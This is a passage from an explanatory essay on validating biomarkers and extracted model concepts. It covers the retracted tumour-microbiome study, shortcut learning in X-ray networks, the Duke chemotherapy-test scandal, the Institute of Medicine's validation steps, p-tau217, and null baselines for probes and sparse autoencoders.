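The second case began when Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) reported, in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, that most major types of cancer have their own characteristic mixture of microbes. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US collection of genetic sequences from thousands of tumours. Its creators wanted to study human genes, but a sequencing machine reads all the DNA in a sample, including any from bacteria or viruses. Models trained on the microbial counts could tell one cancer from all others with 95 to 100 percent accuracy in most cases. The team had worried about contamination, and its strictest filter discarded up to 92.3 percent of the sequence data.

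To get the counts, the team took all the reads (short stretches of sequence) that the Atlas had failed to match to the human genome, compared them with a database of microbial genomes, and counted the matches for each genus. It then normalized the counts to remove differences between sequencing centres, and trained the models on the results.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious when they looked at which microbes the models relied on. The most important one for recognizing a cancer of the adrenal gland was Hepandensovirus. Steven Salzberg, one of the critics, told Retraction Watch that this virus infects shrimp. For prostate cancer, the most important was a microbe from hot vents on the sea floor, according to Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*. Gihawi and colleagues acknowledged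 that implausible microbes were not enough to refute the study, but they were a reason to go back to the raw data. An SAE feature might not give such a clue, because it doesn't come with a name that a biologist could recognize as implausible.

The reanalysis found two errors, the first of which was in the read counts. Matching against the human genome had failed to remove between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads per sample. Some of the thousands of unfinished genomes in the microbial database included human DNA labeled as bacterial, so the remaining human reads could be counted as bacterial. The database also lacked the human genome, to which those reads could have been assigned instead. In one bladder tumour, the original study had counted 327,985 reads from Streptococcus. Gihawi and colleagues found one read when they used a database of finished genomes that included the human genome.

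*Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, by Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), extended the comparison to 4,550 samples that the original study had also used. Half of the original counts were at least 56 times too high. The new pipeline still found human papillomavirus, the established cause of most cervical cancers, at more than 1,000 reads in 50 of 64 cervical tumours.

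The second error, in the normalization, explains the shrimp virus. None of the 79 adrenal samples and almost none of the other 17,500 samples contained any reads from the virus. But after normalization, 71 of the 79 had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 samples from all other groups had a value that low. A model could therefore use this normalization artifact to recognize adrenal cancer almost perfectly.

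A simplified example shows how a correction can do this. Suppose centre X sequenced only adrenal tumours, while centre Y sequenced all the others. The software finds that counts from X tend to be low, so it adds 0.2 to every value from X. A virus that is absent everywhere had the same value in all samples before the correction, but afterwards its value is 0.2 higher in the adrenal tumours. In the real data, as Zhu and colleagues explain, ten cancer types, including the adrenal one, came only from the University of North Carolina, and another centre had handled only four types. They conclude that adjusting for the centre introduced information about the cancer. Gihawi and colleagues were more cautious and wrote that they did not know exactly where the normalization went wrong.

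To measure its effect, they selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, so the table contained no information. Then they replaced each zero with its normalized value and ran the original team's code. The resulting models classified the 32 cancer types with a median sensitivity of 0.94 and a median specificity of 0.90. For 14 of the 32 types, they did at least as well as the published models.

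The original team defended its conclusion in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), pointing out that it had never given the normalization software the cancer types. But the software in the centre X example doesn't need them either, only the centre. More convincingly, the team had trained separate models within each of seven sequencing centres, on both raw and normalized counts. The models trained on raw counts did as well as those trained on normalized counts and relied on similar microbes. This is the same check as computing the AUROC within clinic A, and it is good evidence that normalization had not produced all of the models' success.

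But the raw counts in this comparison were the inflated ones. Sepich-Poore and colleagues estimated that only about 1 percent of the nearly 60,000 genomes in their database contained human DNA, which is still about 600 genomes. Ge and colleagues explain that the usual contaminants are sequences that the human genome repeats in very many copies, so even one contaminated genome can match tens of thousands of human reads from a single sample.

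One result in the defence weakens it. The Atlas contains whole-genome data and data on RNA, the molecule that carries copies of active genes. Ge and colleagues left out the RNA data because the laboratories had captured the RNA by a chemical tail that bacterial RNA lacks, so any bacteria found there are almost certainly contaminants. Sepich-Poore and colleagues trained models on 184 bacterial genera that an independent study had also found in tumours. Average accuracy was 79 percent across 32 cancer types with the RNA data and 77 percent across 24 types with the genome data. If Ge and colleagues are right about the RNA, models can identify cancers from contaminants about as well as from whatever the genome data contain.

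Sepich-Poore and colleagues also repeated their work with cleaner databases, and even with their critics' pipeline, and still found signatures specific to each cancer. *Nature* asked outside experts to review both sides and retracted the original paper in June 2024. All its authors agreed to the retraction. Rob Knight, who led the study, said the retraction was warranted but the major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* (2024).

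Later evidence mostly contradicts him. *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer* (2025) examined 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer in a separate British collection, and only colorectal tumours had clearly distinct microbes. Two people worked on both this paper and the 2023 critique, but the data were new. The colorectal result is plausible, since the bowel is normally full of bacteria.

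More than a dozen other studies had used the faulty data and reported further links between microbes and cancer, which would have looked like confirmation to readers. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of these studies, on predicting survival and drug response, after they reprocessed their data and could not reproduce their results.

### Hospitals and scanners in medical images

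In both of these cases, people chose what to measure. A deep network trained on images finds its own signals in the pixels, so it can pick up the plastic without anyone measuring it.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the Maryland images, a much larger difference than between clinics A and B. Ranking all Mount Sinai images above all Maryland images gave an AUROC of 0.86, and a network could identify the hospital an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. One visible cue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image.

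The pneumonia network had an AUROC of 0.93 on held-out images from these two hospitals but 0.82 on images from a third, in Indiana. An AUROC of 0.82 is still well above chance, so the network had learned something about pneumonia. To test how much the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals mattered, Zech and colleagues varied it by choosing which images to train on. Making pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other improved the score on held-out images from the two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

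In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks on about 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans, which an X-ray shouldn't be able to show. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Some of this may come from real anatomy, because men and women have different knees and may differ in how much beer they drink. The networks could also use differences between clinics and machines, and the researchers warned that if one such cue is blocked, the network may turn to another.

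Researchers call this shortcut learning. A probe or an SAE that finds a feature for the hospital in such a network has worked correctly. The mistake comes afterwards, if somebody names the feature after the disease because it is most active on images of sick lungs.

### Randomizing, matching and looking within sites

The most reliable remedy is to randomize the order of the samples before measuring them. Suppose a laboratory has 100 samples from cancer patients and 100 from healthy people, and can process 100 a day. If it runs all the cancer samples on the second day, a signal that only identifies the day has an AUROC of 1. If it randomizes the order, each day will usually get between 43 and 57 cancer samples, and the same signal will then score at most about 0.57. This works even if the laboratory doesn't know what might change overnight, such as the temperature, the technician or a worn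 part in the machine.

Zhang and colleagues studied a blood cancer with the same kind of machine as Petricoin's team. They put samples from four patients and four healthy people on every chip, in random positions, and reported 94 percent sensitivity and specificity on 85 test samples. This chip layout prevents the noise-region problem, but it can't remove differences that existed before the samples reached the laboratory. The healthy people had come for routine examinations, and their median age was 45, compared with 52 for the patients. A protein that changes with age, or with the stress of a hospital stay, could still separate the groups.

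Researchers can deal with confounders like age by matching, which means choosing controls who resemble the patients in everything but the disease. In the two-clinic study, a researcher could pair the 20 healthy people at clinic A with 20 of its 80 sick people, and the 20 sick people at clinic B with 20 of its 80 healthy ones. Both clinics would then be half sick and half healthy, and the plastic would score 0.5. But she would have to discard 120 of her 200 people. She can also match only on what was recorded, so an unrecorded difference in tubes would remain unless it happened to coincide with the difference between clinics.

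A later ovarian cancer project, described in *Development of a Multiprotein Classifier*, combined several of these precautions. The team measured 92 known proteins in women with early cancer and in healthy women of similar age. It randomly assigned samples to plates, balancing the plates by hospital, diagnosis and age. It developed the test on samples from Minneapolis and Houston and validated it on samples from four other places, including Milan.

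When the data already exist, the researcher can analyse each site separately, as with clinic A. Of the 10,000 pairs, 3,200 come from the same clinic, and these are the only pairs that knowing the clinic cannot help rank. A real marker should rank most of them correctly. She can also shuffle the diagnoses within each clinic. The plastic still scores exactly 0.8 afterwards, because each clinic keeps its number of sick people, so the whole score comes from the clinic. Shuffling across the entire study would lower the score to about 0.5 and hide the confounder, as it did with proliferation in the breast cancer signatures.

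Success within one site is not conclusive either. If clinic A's specialists see their patients in the morning and healthy visitors come in the afternoon, time of day is a confounder within the clinic.

Negative controls can reveal confounders that nobody thought of. A negative control is a test in which the suspected cause is absent, so any signal must have another source. The noise region of the spectra, the table of zeros and the question about refried beans were all negative controls. Microbe studies usually use a blank, a tube without tissue that goes through every step alongside the real samples. *Emerging technologies and current challenges in intratumoral microbiota research* recommends processing several blanks with every batch, and reports that such controls have led to corrections and retractions of prominent studies. But each control covers only part of the process. A blank can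 reveal bacteria in the chemicals, but it would not have revealed the adrenal tag in the microbiome study, because that came from software applied to the counts.

Some of these checks take little work once the model is trained. The researcher can compute a feature's AUROC separately for each hospital, and she can test whether the feature identifies the hospital among healthy people, who have no disease for it to detect. She can also run the model on images with the lungs blacked out, so that only the borders remain. If she can get scans of the same patients from two machines, she can see whether the feature differs between them.

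### When a later correction cannot work

All the checks on existing data need some overlap between batch and outcome. Suppose a protein averages 10 units in healthy people at clinic B, 15 in healthy people at clinic A and 18 in sick people at clinic A. The first two groups differ only by clinic, so clinic A adds 5 units. The last two differ only by disease, which adds 3. The researcher can subtract the 5 units and keep the 3 if the clinic affects sick and healthy people equally.

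Now suppose that clinic A has only sick people and clinic B only healthy ones. She sees an average of 18 at A and 10 at B, and the difference of 8 is the sum of two unknown effects. The disease might account for 3 units and the clinic for 5, but the data would look the same if either one accounted for all 8. If she removes the average difference between the clinics, she also removes any effect of the disease. If she tells the software to preserve the difference between sick and healthy people, it also preserves any effect of the clinic. More patients from the same clinics wouldn't help, and neither would a better algorithm, because she has no data on healthy people at clinic A.

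This was true of the ovarian spectra that the laboratory ran in two blocks, controls first. The microbiome data had some overlap because several centres had sequenced more than one cancer, but the overlap was so uneven that the correction added a signal instead of removing one. McShane and colleagues therefore ask researchers to check, before a test reaches a clinical trial, whether the batch, instrument, chemicals or operator could explain its link with the outcome.

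Examining a model trained on such data cannot settle the matter either, as the example of the two wheat farms shows. If a hospital scans every patient with a disease on one machine and every healthy person on another, researchers would learn more from scanning a few dozen healthy people on the first machine than from another 10,000 scans collected the same way as before.

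## What proof did omics come to require of a new biomarker?

By the mid-2000s, statisticians had described most of these mistakes in print, but researchers had no agreed procedure to follow before using an omics test on patients. The Institute of Medicine proposed one in 2012, after doctors at Duke University had used tests that did not work to choose treatments for cancer patients.

### The Duke chemotherapy tests

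Several drugs can treat the same cancer, and doctors often cannot tell in advance which one will help a particular patient. In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke reported in *Nature Medicine* that gene activity could guide the choice. They used the NCI60, a standard panel of lab-grown cancer cell lines, and public data on how strongly each chemotherapy drug slows the growth of each line. For a given drug, the team picked the most sensitive and the most resistant lines, selected the genes whose activity differed most between them, and trained a model on those genes. The model then used the gene activity of a patient's tumour to estimate how likely the drug was to work.

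The team reported success with seven drugs, and two papers in 2007 seemed to support the method. One applied it to breast cancer patients in a European trial and suggested that choosing drugs this way might have raised the response rate from 44 to 70 percent. The other extended it to cisplatin, a drug that kills cells by damaging their DNA. The published cisplatin signature included ERCC1 and ERCC4, two genes that help cells repair DNA, so it seemed to make biological sense.

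Researchers at MD Anderson wanted to use the method, so Baggerly and Coombes, who had earlier reanalysed the ovarian cancer spectra, examined it. The published description was too vague to follow, so they had to work backwards from the figures and gene lists to what the team must have done. They describe the errors they found in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (2009). In the cisplatin list, the gene names had slipped by one row, so each name stood beside its neighbour's data. Once they undid the shift, 41 of the 45 measurements matched those that the team's software would select. The other four were for ERCC1, ERCC4 and another DNA repair gene. These genes made the signature plausible, but the software had not selected them, and two of the four measurements were not on the type of chip that had produced the data.

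The team had also swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" for the drug pemetrexed, so a working model would have recommended it to the patients it was least likely to help. The data for testing the doxorubicin model supposedly covered 122 patients but contained only 84 distinct samples. One of them appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. For cyclophosphamide, the published AUROC was 0.943, but Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348, worse than chance, when they rebuilt the predictions. The cell lines could not have shown who would respond to cyclophosphamide anyway, because it works only after the body converts it into another substance and has no direct effect on cells in a dish.

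Potti and Nevins replied that most of the errors were clerical and that the tests had succeeded on independent data. But when Baggerly and Coombes applied the method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

By then, three trials at Duke were using the tests to choose drugs for patients with lung or breast cancer. The Institute of Medicine's enrolment figures add up to 127 patients, while Baggerly (2026), in *Rigor and Reproducibility*, gives 117. Duke's ethics board had considered the risk small because the tests only chose among standard treatments. The committee that judged the trials' scientific merit had apparently relied on the journals' decisions to publish.

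In the autumn of 2009, after questions from the National Cancer Institute, Duke suspended the trials and asked two outside statisticians to review the tests. During the review, the Duke team posted new validation data for cisplatin. Baggerly found that 43 of the 59 samples were mislabeled and that the gene names were wrong for the other 16. He reported this to Duke, but university leaders did not tell the reviewers because they feared biasing them. The reviewers could not find a description detailed enough to replicate the papers, yet they concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed". The trials resumed early in 2010.

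The National Cancer Institute then asked for the raw data, and Duke discovered that several validation sets differed from their original sources. In one set of 133 breast cancer patients, 12 responders were labeled as non-responders and 12 non-responders as responders. The totals, 34 and 99, were still correct, so checking only the totals would not have revealed the errors. The test succeeded with the altered labels but failed when the true ones were used.

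Duke ended the trials between November 2010 and February 2011, and journals retracted the main papers. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) records the official finding against Potti. Investigators concluded that he had fabricated information in six grant applications and nine papers, according to Grens in *Oncologist Found Guilty of Misconduct*.

Baggerly calls the case pathological but notes that he had seen similar mix-ups without any sign of fraud. A good procedure should catch a swapped label whether the swap was accidental or deliberate. At Duke, a plausible mechanism and a series of apparent validations had satisfied reviewers, but both depended on data that the developers had handled and nobody else had checked in time.

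### The Institute of Medicine's process

The process that the Institute of Medicine recommended has these main steps:

1. Define the test. The researchers write down what it measures, how they calculate the result, and which patients and which decision it is for. This prevents them from validating it for one purpose and using it for another. The Duke team had checked its cisplatin test on ovarian cancers but first used it to treat lung cancer.
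2. Lock the test. From this point on, nobody changes the calculation, so nobody can adjust it until it succeeds.
3. Confirm it blind on independent samples. The people who calculate the results don't know the patients' outcomes. This guards against overfitting, against batch effects peculiar to the first laboratory, and against researchers who steer the results, knowingly or not.
4. Release the data and the code, so that outsiders can find slips such as a shifted row.
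5. Validate the assay, which is the laboratory procedure that produces the measurements. A certified clinical laboratory checks that repeated measurements agree and that the result still tracks the disease. This guards against a test that works only on one machine or in one technician's hands.
6. Test its clinical use, ideally in a randomized trial. An accurate test may still tell doctors nothing that would improve a patient's treatment.

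The Institute draws a "bright line" before the last step. Researchers who change the test after that point have to validate it again.

A locked model is a fully specified procedure that researchers do not change once validation begins. A list of genes is not enough, because the result also depends on how the laboratory normalizes the data, how much weight each gene has, and where the cutoff lies between "sensitive" and "resistant". If the software makes random choices, the researchers also have to fix the random seed, the number that determines those choices. The Duke team had not fixed a seed and had used different cutoffs for breast and ovarian tumours.

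The checklist by McShane and colleagues also requires that the calculation work for one patient at a time. Suppose a laboratory subtracts the average of each batch from every patient's score. A patient who scores 12 would end up with +4 in a batch that averages 8 but −1 in a batch that averages 13, so her treatment could depend on whose samples were in her batch.

Independent samples offer little protection if researchers don't lock the test before running it on them. A worthless test has a 5 percent chance of passing at a threshold of 0.05. If the researchers try ten independent versions of it on the new samples, the chance that at least one will pass is about 40 percent.

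For a concept from an AI model, the lock would have to cover the model's weights, the SAE, the feature's number, how the input is prepared, and the cutoff. If the wheat researcher retrains her SAE before the confirmation, number 212 in the new dictionary may be a different feature. She could avoid this by locking the width of the stripe instead.

The Institute ranks confirmation on samples from several institutions above confirmation at a single one. Researchers may go ahead without a plausible mechanism to explain a test, although the Institute expects tests that have one to hold up more often. The cisplatin signature is a warning that such an explanation supports a model only if somebody has verified that the genes in the explanation are the genes in the model.

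The Institute believes its process would have prevented the problems at Duke. Releasing data and code alone would not have been enough, since the Duke team had posted much of both, and some of the posted data were wrong. Blind confirmation protects better against false labels, because people who never receive the outcomes cannot swap them.

*The building blocks of successful translation of proteomics to the clinic* (Kearney, Boniface and colleagues, 2018) describes two blood tests that followed these rules. Kearney and Boniface worked for the companies that sell them. One test estimates whether a lump in the lung is benign. The developers started with 371 proteins, 190 of which they could routinely detect in blood. They kept the 32 that best separated 72 patients with benign lumps from 72 with cancer, assembled a million panels of ten proteins from those 32, and chose the five proteins that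 appeared most often in the best panels. Such a wide search invites overfitting, so the main evidence for the test comes from the next step, in which the developers locked the test and applied it to 104 new patients, some from a site that had not taken part in the discovery.

Some successful tests broke the rules early on. The Institute of Medicine found that the developers of MammaPrint, the commercial version of the 70-gene breast cancer signature, had at one point reused discovery samples for confirmation. So had the developers of AlloMap, a test for the rejection of transplanted hearts. A test that broke a rule may still be valid, but outsiders have less reason to trust it until someone repeats the confirmation properly.

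### Pepe's five phases

*Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer* (Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues, 2001) set out an earlier scheme, which orders the evidence by what a marker is supposed to do. In phase 1, researchers look for differences between tumours and healthy tissue. In phase 2, they check whether a practical test, such as a blood test, separates people with the disease from people without it. In phase 3, they test stored samples, taken when people were healthy, to see whether the marker was already abnormal in those who later fell ill. In phase 4, they screen people and follow up the positive results to learn what kinds of cancer the test finds and how many false alarms it causes. In phase 5, they measure whether screening reduces deaths.

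Phase 3 tests for early detection and also rules out explanations that phase 2 leaves open. A marker that separates patients from healthy people in phase 2 may reflect a hospital stay, a treatment or the stress of a diagnosis. None of these can explain a difference found in phase 3, where the blood was drawn years before the diagnosis.

A marker can pass the first four phases and fail the fifth. In a British trial of more than 200,000 women, regular tests for the protein CA-125 led doctors to find ovarian cancers at an earlier stage, but deaths from the disease did not fall significantly, as Menon and colleagues reported in 2021. CA-125 is nonetheless a real sign of ovarian cancer. For an extracted concept, phases 1 to 3 bear on whether it is true, and phases 4 and 5 mostly on whether it is useful.

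### Replication in genetics

Genetics arrived at a simpler rule after many reported findings failed to replicate. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers usually studied candidate genes, chosen because known biology suggested a link to a disease. They compared a few hundred people and often accepted a p-value below 0.05. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn, Lohmueller and colleagues, 2002) examined 166 reported associations that had been studied at least three times and found that only six had replicated consistently.

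Some of the unsuccessful candidates had attractive explanations. For example, many papers on depression studied genes that affect the brain chemical serotonin. Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019) tested 18 well-known candidate genes for depression in samples of up to 443,264 people and found that, as a group, they were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. This resembles the comparison with random breast cancer signatures, except that the depression genes lacked even the association.

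In a genome-wide association study, researchers test variants across the whole genome instead of choosing genes in advance. This amounts to roughly a million independent tests in people of European descent. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives the usual threshold, a p-value of 0.00000005. A variant that passes it must then show an effect in the same direction in a separate, sufficiently large sample, and leading journals came to expect this before publishing a finding.

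The rule has been very successful at producing associations that last, but it doesn't identify causes. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so a strong result marks a stretch of DNA rather than a particular gene. Variants inside the gene FTO are reliably associated with body weight, but later experiments suggest that they act largely through two other genes some distance away. The association was real but the obvious label for it was probably wrong, and the same can happen with an SAE feature.

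### A marker that passed: p-tau217

In Alzheimer's disease, the protein amyloid forms plaques in the brain and another protein, tau, forms tangles. P-tau217 is tau with a phosphate group at position 217, and its level in the blood rises as amyloid builds up. A blood test for it is useful because, until recently, doctors could detect these changes in living patients only with expensive brain scans or samples of spinal fluid.

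Palmqvist, Janelidze and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminative Accuracy of Plasma Phospho-tau217*, tested p-tau217 in 1,402 people from three very different cohorts. In blood drawn before death from 81 brain donors in Arizona, p-tau217 distinguished those with Alzheimer's changes at autopsy from those without, with an AUROC of 0.89. Among 699 people in Sweden, it distinguished Alzheimer's dementia from other brain diseases with an AUROC of 0.96. The third cohort was a large Colombian family, some of whose members carry a mutation that causes Alzheimer's in middle age. Carriers had higher levels than non-carriers in the family from about age 25, roughly 20 years before memory problems usually begin.

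It is hard to think of a confounder that could explain all three results. The cohorts came from different countries, and the researchers identified the disease by autopsy in one, by clinical diagnosis in another and by a mutation in the third. In the Colombian family, the difference also appeared long before anyone fell ill, which is the kind of evidence phase 3 requires.

Other groups then repeated the finding with other assays. Ashton, Brum and colleagues (2024) tested 786 people in three further cohorts with a commercial assay and obtained AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.96 for abnormal amyloid. Also in 2024, Palmqvist, Tideman and colleagues studied 1,213 Swedish patients with cognitive symptoms, using a test that combines p-tau217 with a measurement of amyloid. They locked its cutoffs beforehand with data from an earlier, separate cohort. The test was right in 91 percent of cases, compared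 with 73 percent for dementia specialists and 61 percent for primary care doctors working without it. In drug trials, p-tau217 fell in patients who received donanemab, which removes amyloid from the brain, compared with patients on placebo. Because patients were assigned to the drug at random, this link with amyloid cannot come from a difference between clinics.

Regulators accepted the marker soon afterwards. In 2025, the FDA cleared a test based on the ratio of p-tau217 to a form of amyloid. Among 499 people with cognitive impairment, scans or spinal fluid tests found amyloid in 91.7 percent of those with a positive result and no amyloid in 97.3 percent of those with a negative result. Just under a fifth of the results were inconclusive. On August 24, 2026, the agency cleared a test from Roche and Eli Lilly that measures p-tau217 alone. *FDA clears first single-biomarker blood test for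 Alzheimer's* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that it is for people aged 55 and over with signs of cognitive decline, and that doctors can use it to confirm or rule out amyloid. The Alzheimer's Association (2026) counts it as the fourth blood test cleared for the disease. *FDA Clears Two New Blood Tests to Detect Alzheimer's in Adults* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that the agency cleared another within the same week, and that one of the two is open to patients as young as 40.

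Researchers are now studying whether p-tau217 can also forecast the disease in healthy people. ABC News' *Study shows blood test can help identify people at high risk* (2026) and Mass General Brigham's *Blood Test Predicts Alzheimer’s Disease Risk* (2026) both describe evidence that it may. This use needs its own validation, even though the molecule is the same. Suppose a test detects 90 percent of people with amyloid and gives a negative result to 90 percent of those without. Among 1,000 patients with symptoms, 500 of whom have amyloid, it gives 450 true positives and 50 false ones, so a positive result is right 90 percent of the time. Among 1,000 healthy people, 150 of whom have amyloid, it gives 135 true positives and 85 false ones, so a positive result is right only 61 percent of the time. Individual patients may also have confounders such as chronic kidney disease, which tends to raise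 p-tau217 in the blood whatever the state of the brain.

P-tau217 had an advantage that a newly extracted feature lacks. Researchers had known for decades that tau tangles are part of Alzheimer's disease, so they were choosing among a few forms of one protein. P-tau217's success shows how much evidence a true marker can accumulate within a few years, but we can learn little from it about the chances of a candidate found by a blind search through thousands.

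### How many candidates survive, and what strict standards cost

Those chances are low. The two estimates in the opening section of the share of proposed biomarkers that reach patients range from under 1 percent to about 3 percent. Nobody keeps a complete register of proposed biomarkers, so a more precise figure isn't available.

For extracted concepts, the number of false candidates matters more. Ioannidis and Panagiotou (2011) took 35 biomarker associations from highly cited papers and looked up the largest later study of each. Only 15 were statistically significant in those later studies. Baggerly cites attempts by two drug companies to repeat published laboratory findings. Amgen confirmed 6 of 53, and Bayer confirmed 14 of 67. These samples are neither random nor directly comparable, and a failed repetition can be mistaken. Still, they suggest that a prominent finding without independent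 confirmation is more likely than not to fail when tested again.

One objection to strict standards is that they also discard true but weak signals. In genetics, for example, a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting a given effect at a threshold of 0.05 has only a 0.4 percent chance of detecting it at the genome-wide threshold. To get back to 80 percent, the researchers would need about five times as many people.

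By 2010, for example, the variants that had passed the significance threshold explained about 5 percent of the differences in height between people. Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010) estimated the effect of nearly 300,000 common variants together, without requiring any single one to pass, and found that they explained 45 percent. Most of the signal was therefore in variants that had failed the threshold. By 2022, with data from 5.4 million people, geneticists had identified about 12,000 of them individually.

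The objection is right that the threshold rejects some real variants, but that doesn't justify announcing weak candidates as findings. Yang and colleagues showed that the rejected variants contained a real signal, but they couldn't tell which of them were real. The later studies could, at the same threshold, because they had far more participants.

Researchers can also reduce the loss by using a lenient search to choose a few candidates and a strict test to confirm them. The threshold is severe only because it accounts for every candidate tested. If the wheat researcher tests all 4,000 features and wants to avoid even one false finding, she needs a p-value below 0.0000125. If she uses her old photographs to choose the 50 most promising features, locks them and tests only those on plants from other farms, 0.001 is enough. With a single locked feature, she can use 0.05. A feature that fails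 in a small confirmation study may still be real, and she can keep it on her list until she has more plants.

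## Is the concept in the model, or did the extraction tool create it?

It makes sense to test first whether the leaf model contains the stripe and whether its forecasts depend on it, because those tests take an afternoon and growing new plants takes a season. But extraction tools nearly always return something. A probe produces an accuracy score and an SAE produces a dictionary of features even if the model has learned nothing, so these tests need a null baseline too.

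### Early controls for probes and saliency maps

A probe is a trained classifier, and a flexible one can work out a property itself from raw details that the model only passes along. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving the same probe a second, meaningless task. They assigned each English word a fixed random label and trained the probe to predict it. The language model could not have learned these labels, so any success came from the probe memorizing words. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one, and found that popular probes had little of it.

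The wheat researcher could do the same with leaf age. Suppose her photographs show eight varieties of wheat, and she tosses a coin for each variety to label it "young" or "old". If her probe scores 95 percent on true age and 91 percent on the coin-toss labels, the scores are weak evidence that the model represents age. Scores of 93 and 60 percent from a simpler probe would be much better evidence.

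Voita and Titov (2020) extended the idea by measuring how much effort a probe needs, reasoning that a clearly represented property should take few examples and a simple rule to read out. Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, extended it to test whether a language model uses the properties a probe can read. They removed from the activations whatever a linear probe could use to predict a property, then checked whether the model's predictions changed. How easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it.

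Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image model, raised a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. If a map explains what the network learned, this should change it drastically. Some methods passed, but the maps from one popular method, guided backpropagation, barely changed when the upper layers became random. Guided backpropagation was mostly tracing edges in the image, which look like an explanation because objects have edges. Binder and colleagues (2023) later criticized the test because a network with only its upper layers randomized still carries much of the original signal forward. Researchers still use the basic comparison between a trained and a random network, and now apply it to SAEs.

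### What a sparse autoencoder optimizes

An SAE converts a list of activations *x* into unit activities *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, none of them negative, and rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum:

*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a direction, which in the leaf model is a list of 500 numbers, and *b* is a constant offset. The dictionary is the set of all 4,000 directions. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that computes the activities, to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

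loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity. If λ is 0.01, a unit with an activity of 0.5 adds 0.005 to the loss, so activating it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error by more than 0.005. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activities, say 20 out of 4,000, setting the rest to zero.

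Neither version rewards a direction for meaning something or for affecting the model's output. (Some researchers do train dictionaries against the output, as in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024).) Many dictionaries can therefore reach about the same loss. Suppose the leaf model records which way a leaf points as a position on a circle. One dictionary might cover the circle with twelve directions, placed like the hours on a clock, while another places its twelve at the half-hours. If leaves point every way equally often, the two dictionaries fit equally well. The circle is really in the model, but a feature labeled "leaf points to one o'clock" depends on where the training run placed the dictionary's directions.

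The preference for few active units can also distort a concept. In a language model, a unit for "starts with the letter L" may not activate on the word "lion", because a separate unit for "lion" already includes that information and the extraction method favors one active unit over two. A researcher who reads the dictionary literally would conclude that the model's concept of words beginning with L leaves out "lion".

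An SAE can reconstruct much of its input while recovering almost none of the directions that produced it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations built from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, combined about 20 of them in each sample, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active units. They counted a direction as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 that they are perpendicular. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three types explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions, with one finding only 3 of the 3,200.

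When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained 71 percent of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43 percent of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. This is a problem for discovery, because a pattern that experts have overlooked may well be rare.

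### Random dictionaries and random networks

In a real model, nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose learning they restricted. They used the language model Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 units. In one variant, the directions stayed at their random starting values, and training changed only when each unit activated. In another, the patterns that activate each unit stayed random. In a "soft-frozen" variant, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value.

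The soft-frozen dictionaries did almost as well as ordinary ones. In one comparison, the soft-frozen dictionary explained 79 percent of the variance and the ordinary one explained 85 percent. For the readability score, a language model described each feature from examples, and another copy used the description to guess which of 100 passages would activate it. Average accuracy was 0.88 for the soft-frozen dictionary and 0.90 for the ordinary one.

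The soft-frozen dictionaries still had room to learn a good deal, however. The limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space is nearly perpendicular to almost any concept, so turning it 37 degrees toward a real one would raise their cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.6. The fully frozen variants are a stricter comparison, and they explained only 58 and 60 percent of the variance. Reconstruction can therefore be used to distinguish a trained dictionary from a truly random one.

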